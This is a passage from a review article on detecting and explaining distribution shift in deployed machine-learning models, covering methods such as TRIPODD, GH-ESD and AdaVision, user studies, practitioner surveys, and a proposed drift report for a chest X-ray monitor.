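Other methods start from the model's errors instead of describing a shift and then measuring its harm. *Interpretable Model Drift Detection* (Panda, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) presents TRIPODD, which raises an alarm when an input feature's contribution to the model's accuracy changes. Let R(S) be the model's average error when it receives only the features in set S, with the others set to zero. The contribution of feature k is R(S) − R(S with k added). TRIPODD calculates this contribution on old and new labelled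 data for many choices of S, and takes the largest difference between the old and new values. It sets the alarm threshold by mixing old and new examples and repeating the calculation 100 times.

In one test with artificial data, the correct answer depended at first on three features, then on only two of them. TRIPODD identified the features involved, while two methods that examine only the inputs identified none. On five real datasets, the input-only methods raised an alarm at every new window of data. Nobody knows when those datasets actually changed, so the false alarms can't be counted, but constant alarms don't help an operator decide when to act.

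TRIPODD's default settings leave 200 labelled examples on each side for the comparison. At 80% accuracy, each side's estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so small changes will be hard to detect. The test also ignores the direction of a change, so it can flag a feature that has become more useful. It also requires named input features, such as a patient's age. An image classifier receives pixels, so it has no single input for "the patient is lying down" that could be set to zero.

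*GH-ESD* looks for slices of image data where an object detector makes mistakes. A language model lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night", and adds others based on captions of the data. A vision-language model then scores each object from 0 to 1 for how well it fits each description. The system keeps a description only if errors become more common as the score rises. This is a stricter test than a high error rate alone, which could come from a poorly defined group.

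For example, it kept a description of dumpsters that look like trucks. It rejected "very distant cars" because the error rate didn't rise consistently with the score, and it found too few cars hidden by trees to decide. On a new benchmark of slices defined by experts, on average 73% of the ten best-matching objects belonged to the right slice, compared with 63% for the best earlier method. The benchmark is cleaner than real data because its creators replaced the detectors' output with the correct answer everywhere outside the chosen slices. The test for a trend also uses the steepest slope among many small groups of objects, which makes a trend more likely to appear by chance. A variant with a standard correlation test did about equally well.

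The slices can help repair a model. The researchers retrained a detector with extra weight on images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person". Its average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while ordinary retraining on bicycle images reached only 28.6.

GH-ESD finds the slices where a model is weak but doesn't measure whether they have grown, so a monitoring team could combine the two kinds of method. Before deployment, the team would use GH-ESD, or Domino for a classifier, to list weak slices in labelled data and record the accuracy in each. After deployment, it would use a verifier to track each slice's share of the data. The first term of the formula then gives an early estimate of the drop in accuracy without new labels, though it will miss any decline in accuracy within the slices.

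### When shift and damage go together

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* tested whether large shifts are more likely to do harm than small ones, using real prompts to chatbots. The researchers trained language models on prompts from one period, group of users or region, and tested them on prompts from another. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on data from the same source as the test prompts, and chose the better answer. The researchers used MAUVE to measure how similar the two sets of prompts were. Lower values mean a larger shift, and random samples from the same collection scored 0.96.

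| What differed | MAUVE | Lost to rival | Beat rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Group of users | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The shift and the losses both increased as the gap in time grew. But the size of the shift didn't predict the losses across different kinds of change. Prompts differed far more between regions than between groups of users, yet the models lost about equally often. The results for time are harder to compare with the others because in those tests the rival was also trained on the earlier months, which should make the two models more alike. A loss also shows only that GPT-4o preferred the rival's answer, not how much better it was.

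A monitor that has tracked one kind of change for a long time could roughly estimate how much that change will lower accuracy. That estimate shouldn't be applied to a new kind of change.

Whether a shift appears harmful also depends on the metric. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added random noise to data from a consumer spending survey. Their drift detector raised an alarm on every batch, but the model's AUROC fell only from 87.00% to 86.99%. In another test, they shifted age and race in COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Accuracy for the protected group fell from 63.9% to 59.8%, but the model's false positive rate, the share of non-reoffenders it wrongly flagged, rose from 37.8% to 70.4%. Accuracy changed less because the model must also have missed fewer reoffenders. A standard tool for explaining which features a model relies on showed little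 change.

An operator should therefore choose the measure before looking at the results. The share-and-accuracy formula also works for false positives if the shares and rates cover only people who did not reoffend.

Laria, Han and colleagues (2026), in *DriftScope*, found a similar problem in image generators that developers had modified, for example to stop them producing nudity. They generated images from 10,000 prompts before and after each modification, and used a sparse autoencoder to measure which concepts had become more or less common. Many had, including some unrelated to the purpose of the modification. The researchers note that a change in how often a concept appears doesn't show whether the generator has lost any ability, so they tested that separately. They generated 240 images of each class in a standard dataset and averaged their CLIP embeddings, then classified real photographs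 by finding the nearest average. If the generator has become worse at drawing frogs, this classifier should get worse at recognising them.

One method for removing nudity hardly changed the usual overall measures of image quality, but it lowered accuracy on one CIFAR-10 class by up to 18.9 points. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so a loss of that size in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 1.9 points. Someone who checked only overall accuracy would probably dismiss the drop as noise, but testing on 100 labelled images from the affected class would usually reveal the loss.

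## Whether descriptions help the people who run a system

Labels can show whether a described shift is doing harm, but someone has to decide to collect them. An operator who gets an alarm can also ignore it, investigate, restrict the system's use, retrain the model or report the problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 papers, tool websites and other sources, adds options such as cutting off a faulty data source, going back to an earlier version or switching to a fallback model. A description could help with most of these choices but can't settle any of them alone.

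| Choice | What a description could add | What the operator still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the alarm | The change is familiar, such as more pneumonia in January | Whether the model copes as well as in earlier winters |
| Investigate | A place to start, such as one type of machine | Whether the described change is the cause |
| Collect labels | Which images to label | The model's accuracy on them |
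| Restrict use | A rule that staff can follow, such as "no portable X-rays" | Whether the extra errors occur only in those images |
| Retrain | Which new examples to collect | Whether the new data are sound |
| Report the problem | A statement that a manufacturer or clinician can check | Rates and example images to support it |

Descriptions matter most when staff have to restrict where a system is used, because they can't follow a rule about a direction in an embedding space. A wrong description can also do the most damage in this case. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that delays releasing a self-driving model in snowy areas because it seems to miss stop signs in snow. If the model detects stop signs just as well in snow, the delay achieves nothing and the real weakness remains.

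### How teams investigate alarms now

*Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners in banking, financial technology, industrial technology and e-commerce. The participants found shifts easy to detect, but in five of the groups they had trouble telling technical faults from harmless changes, and they mostly relied on analysts and other experts to explain what had happened. One team spent "a pretty busy two weeks" tracing a rise in a model's false positives to a changed setting in the step that brought in the source data.

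A description would help with only some of these investigations. Another team took a few months to notice that a filter was excluding a quarter of its data. If the missing records had something in common, such as coming from one country, a description tool could have reported that such records had become rarer. If the filter had dropped records at random, the tool would have had nothing to describe, but a count of records would have revealed the loss. Faults in the data were the most common kind of failure across the groups, so a team should check record counts and missing values before it asks a language model what has changed.

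Some teams already do part of this work by hand when they track each customer group separately. In one case, the errors had changed in every group, with more false positives in some and more false negatives in others. This was an early sign of a fault inside the system, and the team eventually traced it to an outage in a service the system depended on. If only one country's customers had changed, a local holiday or sales campaign would have been a more likely cause. Checking a description at each hospital separately, as suggested earlier, works the same way.

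Naveed and colleagues found a similar pattern, with software now doing most of the detecting and alerting and people doing most of the investigating. Locating the root cause was the most commonly reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 of their 94 sources. The automatic responses were mainly retraining and blocking unacceptable output, which usually follow preset rules whatever the cause. Descriptions would therefore help with investigation, the step where operators have the least support.

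There is little evidence that monitoring tools of any kind work in practice. Of the 78 sources in the review that presented a tool or method, 45 included no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live use. Two reported user studies. The review also cites an earlier survey of AI in healthcare, which found little evidence or practical guidance on monitoring performance.

Three staff members of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised Zhou and colleagues on the betting monitor, although the paper states that its contents are not FDA guidance. The paper also cites a 2025 review in *NEJM AI*, by some of the same researchers, for the point that a monitor's performance depends heavily on what it measures. This is an argument for having a monitor generate its own concepts, but it does not show whether clinicians or engineers make better decisions after reading them.

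### What users and experts have said

The most direct evidence comes from the update to the AI scribe at UCSF. The hospital's AI operations team found the concept monitor "more actionable" than the alternatives because it pointed to possible improvements and unexpected effects of the update. Many rheumatologists also said the new drafts had a better structure, less unnecessary information and more precise medication details.

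This is encouraging but weak evidence that descriptions help people make decisions. It is the opinion of one team, which had worked with the researchers and already knew the date of the update. Nobody compared the team's decisions with those of a team that had received only an alarm. The clinicians' comments also fit some of the monitor's concepts better than others. For example, corrections of inaccurate details rose in one stream, which doesn't obviously match the clinicians' impression that medication details had become more precise.

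The evidence from *RadDiff* is weaker still. *RadDiff* reports that radiologists judged its descriptions of patient groups to be clinically consistent and that the findings match known clinical patterns. But a language model could propose such patterns without the images, as with the city trends described earlier. Checking for plausibility also disfavors the most useful findings, which are real changes that nobody expected. No one used the descriptions to make a decision about a patient or a model.

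### Experiments with people

Controlled studies have instead looked at a related task, in which people try to work out where a model makes mistakes. Johnson and colleagues trained a model to detect objects in everyday photographs, then grouped its mistakes with two tools, Domino and PlaneSpot. Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups of 20 images and described where they thought the model did badly. For comparison, some groups were random selections of mistakes.

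The researchers then checked each of the students' descriptions by looking for up to 40 images that fitted it and measuring the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points lower than on that kind of object in general. They found enough matching images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
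|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino clearly helped, while PlaneSpot's advantage over random mistakes could be due to chance. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the descriptions were wrong. The students couldn't have spotted the wrong ones by checking how well they fitted the images. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images from either tool were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the tools' groups.

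This happens because the tools select images the model got wrong. Suppose a model misses 10% of stop signs in every kind of weather, and 300 of 3,000 photographs of stop signs show snow. The model misses 30 signs in snow, enough to fill a group of 20 images. The description "stop signs in snow" would fit all 20, and the model would have failed on all of them, even though it misses signs no more often in snow than in other weather. Examples picked by a drift classifier carry the same risk, as explained earlier.

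People also interpreted the same images differently. Three students described each group of images. For 75% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one description differed in meaning from the others, and for 30%, all three differed from each other. An operator who receives a single sentence from a language model doesn't find out that other interpretations were possible.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) presents AdaVision, a tool that lets people test their descriptions as they go. A user types a description such as "stop sign" and gets matching photographs from a collection of five billion. The user marks the ones the model gets wrong, and the tool searches for more like them. GPT-3 also suggests new descriptions to try.

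Forty people trained in machine learning used the full tool for one round of 15 to 20 minutes and a reduced version for another. With the full tool, they found nearly twice as many failures and rated the task as less difficult (3.05 out of 5, compared with 4.10). Twelve people found two or more distinct weaknesses with the full tool, and only one did with the reduced version. Both versions let people search with words, so the study measures the benefit of feedback and suggestions and doesn't show that having a description is better than having none.

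Gao and colleagues also tested captions that Domino wrote automatically. With one captioning method, 62% of the captions were nonsensical or left out the object in question, compared with 33% with the other. One was "a photo of skiing at sandal". The researchers then collected new images to match the sensible captions, and the model failed on 7% to 9% of them, compared with 28% of the images matching descriptions that people had developed with AdaVision. The comparison favours AdaVision, because a person had spent about 20 minutes on each type of object and the researchers used the five descriptions with the most failures. Current models would also write better captions. Still, the students in the other study did well with Domino's groups, which suggests that the captions were a large part of the problem.

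Yan and colleagues came closest to testing how operators act on descriptions. Their tool, VISLIX, explains an object detector's mistakes in words. Six experts in driver-assistance systems tried it for half an hour each and liked it overall, though two said the explanations could be superficial. Three of the experts examined a person detector and saved eight slices of data, and the researchers then retrained the detector to improve it on those slices.

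The researchers chose the extra training images in two ways, by similarity to the images in each slice and by similarity to the slice's written description. The detector's mean average precision rose from 75.4% to 78.8% with the first method and to 78.5% with the second. More training on the ordinary data lowered it to 72.7%. So finding the slices seems to have helped, but choosing images by description gave no overall advantage over choosing them by image similarity, though it did produce the largest gains on most individual slices. The researchers measured these gains on the same validation images they had used to find the slices, so the gains might be smaller on new data.

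### Stopping too soon

An operator who reads a clear sentence about a shift may accept it and stop looking. None of these studies measured this, but some of their results suggest it could happen.

In a survey for *ImageSet2Text*, 198 people rated the system's descriptions of image sets while looking at 16 sample images from each set. On a five-point scale, the descriptions averaged 4.29 for clarity and 3.76 for accuracy, the lowest of the four qualities rated. People did notice gross errors, giving an average of 1.43 for accuracy to well-written descriptions that were deliberately wrong, such as an account of dogs for pictures of cars. An operator faces errors that are harder to notice, such as a description of blur when only the contrast has changed, and may not have the images to check.

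The VISLIX sessions gave mixed evidence. Three experts agreed with the tool's explanation of the car detector's mistakes at airports but suggested additional causes, including labeling errors. The experts also gave low ratings to some wrong explanations. One was that the detector had mistaken towels and pillows for parts of a dog, when they were probably hiding part of the dog.

In another session, however, an expert wondered whether snow made the car detector worse and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The search covered only the detector's mistakes, and the expert adjusted it to include five false detections and eight missed cars. The tool then gave a precision of 0.38 and a recall of 0.27, which implies that it had added three correct detections, since 3/8 = 0.38 and 3/11 = 0.27. The expert concluded that snow could affect the detector. It may, but a search that starts from mistakes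 will make almost any condition look harmful. A fair test would compare the detector's accuracy on a random sample of cars in snow with its accuracy on other cars.

Descriptions that sometimes lead to the wrong cause can still save operators a lot of time, provided that the operators check them. As a rough example, suppose that a tool's descriptions lead to the right cause for 60 of 100 alarms, a plausible but wrong one for 30, and an obviously wrong one for ten. An operator who accepts every plausible description closes 90 cases, a third of them wrongly. If the operator instead spends four hours checking each plausible description and catches 24 of the 30 mistakes, the operator closes 66 cases, six of them wrongly, and fully investigates the other 34. At 80 hours per full investigation, the total is 90 × 4 + 34 × 80 = 3,080 hours, compared with 8,000 hours for investigating all 100 alarms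 without descriptions.

Johnson and colleagues suggest showing people examples that contradict their explanation, though they didn't test whether this helps. For a drift monitor, these could include old images that fit the description and new ones that don't. If "the patient is lying down" is supposed to explain an alarm, the operator should see some of the most unusual new images in which the patient is standing. Zhou and colleagues conclude that experts still need to interpret a monitor's results.

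No published trial seems to compare operators who receive drift descriptions with operators who receive only an alarm. Naveed and colleagues recommend testing monitoring methods by planting faults and measuring how long people take to diagnose them. A trial of descriptions could use this method and give half the operators a description with each alarm. Some descriptions should be deliberately wrong, so the trial could also measure how often a wrong description leads people to a worse decision than an alarm alone.

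Such a trial would need to be larger than the studies above. If operators choose the right action for 50% of alarms without a description and 70% with one, the researchers would need about 93 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if each operator handled several alarms, since one person's decisions tend to be alike.

### What to give the operator

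Until someone runs such a trial, the list of ways descriptions fail is the best guide to writing a useful report. The example below is for a hypothetical chest X-ray monitor.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Description | The patient is lying down. |
| Rate in each set | 12% of reference images (95% interval 8% to 17%) and 31% of deployment images (25% to 38%), from a hand count of 200 random images in each set |
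| Difference | 19 percentage points (11 to 27) |
| Verifier's errors | The verifier found 21 of 24 true cases in the reference sample and 53 of 62 in the deployment sample. It wrongly flagged 9 of the other 176 and 8 of the other 138. |
| Place and time | Only Hospital B, since the second week of March |
| Other candidates | The tool wrote 30 candidates using half the data. Two passed a corrected test on the other half. |
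| Rest of the shift | A classifier separates the two sets with an AUROC of 0.80. This description alone reaches 0.60. |
| Changes to the system | Hospital B began using a new portable machine on 9 March. The model has not changed. |
| Not checked | Whether the model makes more mistakes on these images, and whether Hospital B's patients are more seriously ill than before |
| Next step | Label 100 random images of patients lying down at Hospital B. |

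The operator can tell from this report that the change is real, that the verifier's mistakes are about equally common in both sets, and that most of the shift still has no description. The new machine is an obvious possible cause, but the report doesn't identify it as the cause. The line about what nobody has checked should be easy to find.

The report should also include images. Ten random images that fit the description and ten that don't, from each set, would be more informative than the 20 best matches. Several students in Johnson and colleagues' study asked to see more than the top 20 images, and one wanted to retrieve other images to test a description. A search box that returns random matches from both sets would let an operator do that.

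Listing changes to the system takes little effort, because most teams already record them. One practitioner in the focus groups said their team tracked the versions of its settings but did not automatically compare them with shifts in the data. A monitor could list every software update, new machine and changed setting from the weeks around the estimated date of the shift. For the team that spent two weeks on its false positives, such a list might have been more useful than any description of the data.

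Someone also has to be responsible for acting on the report. Naveed and colleagues found 30 sources that complained of unclear ownership and missing skills, almost as many as complained of difficulty finding root causes. The person who reads the report at a hospital may be unable to change the model's threshold, and the manufacturer who can change it may not have access to the images. The report should therefore name who will investigate and who can restrict the system's use in the meantime.

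Finally, the team should keep each report and add the cause once it is known. In their earlier survey of monitoring research, Leest and colleagues note that engineers often record monitoring decisions only in chat messages or personal notes, where other teams can't use them. After a year or two, the team could use the saved reports to count how often the descriptions had pointed to the right cause at that hospital and how often they had misled someone.
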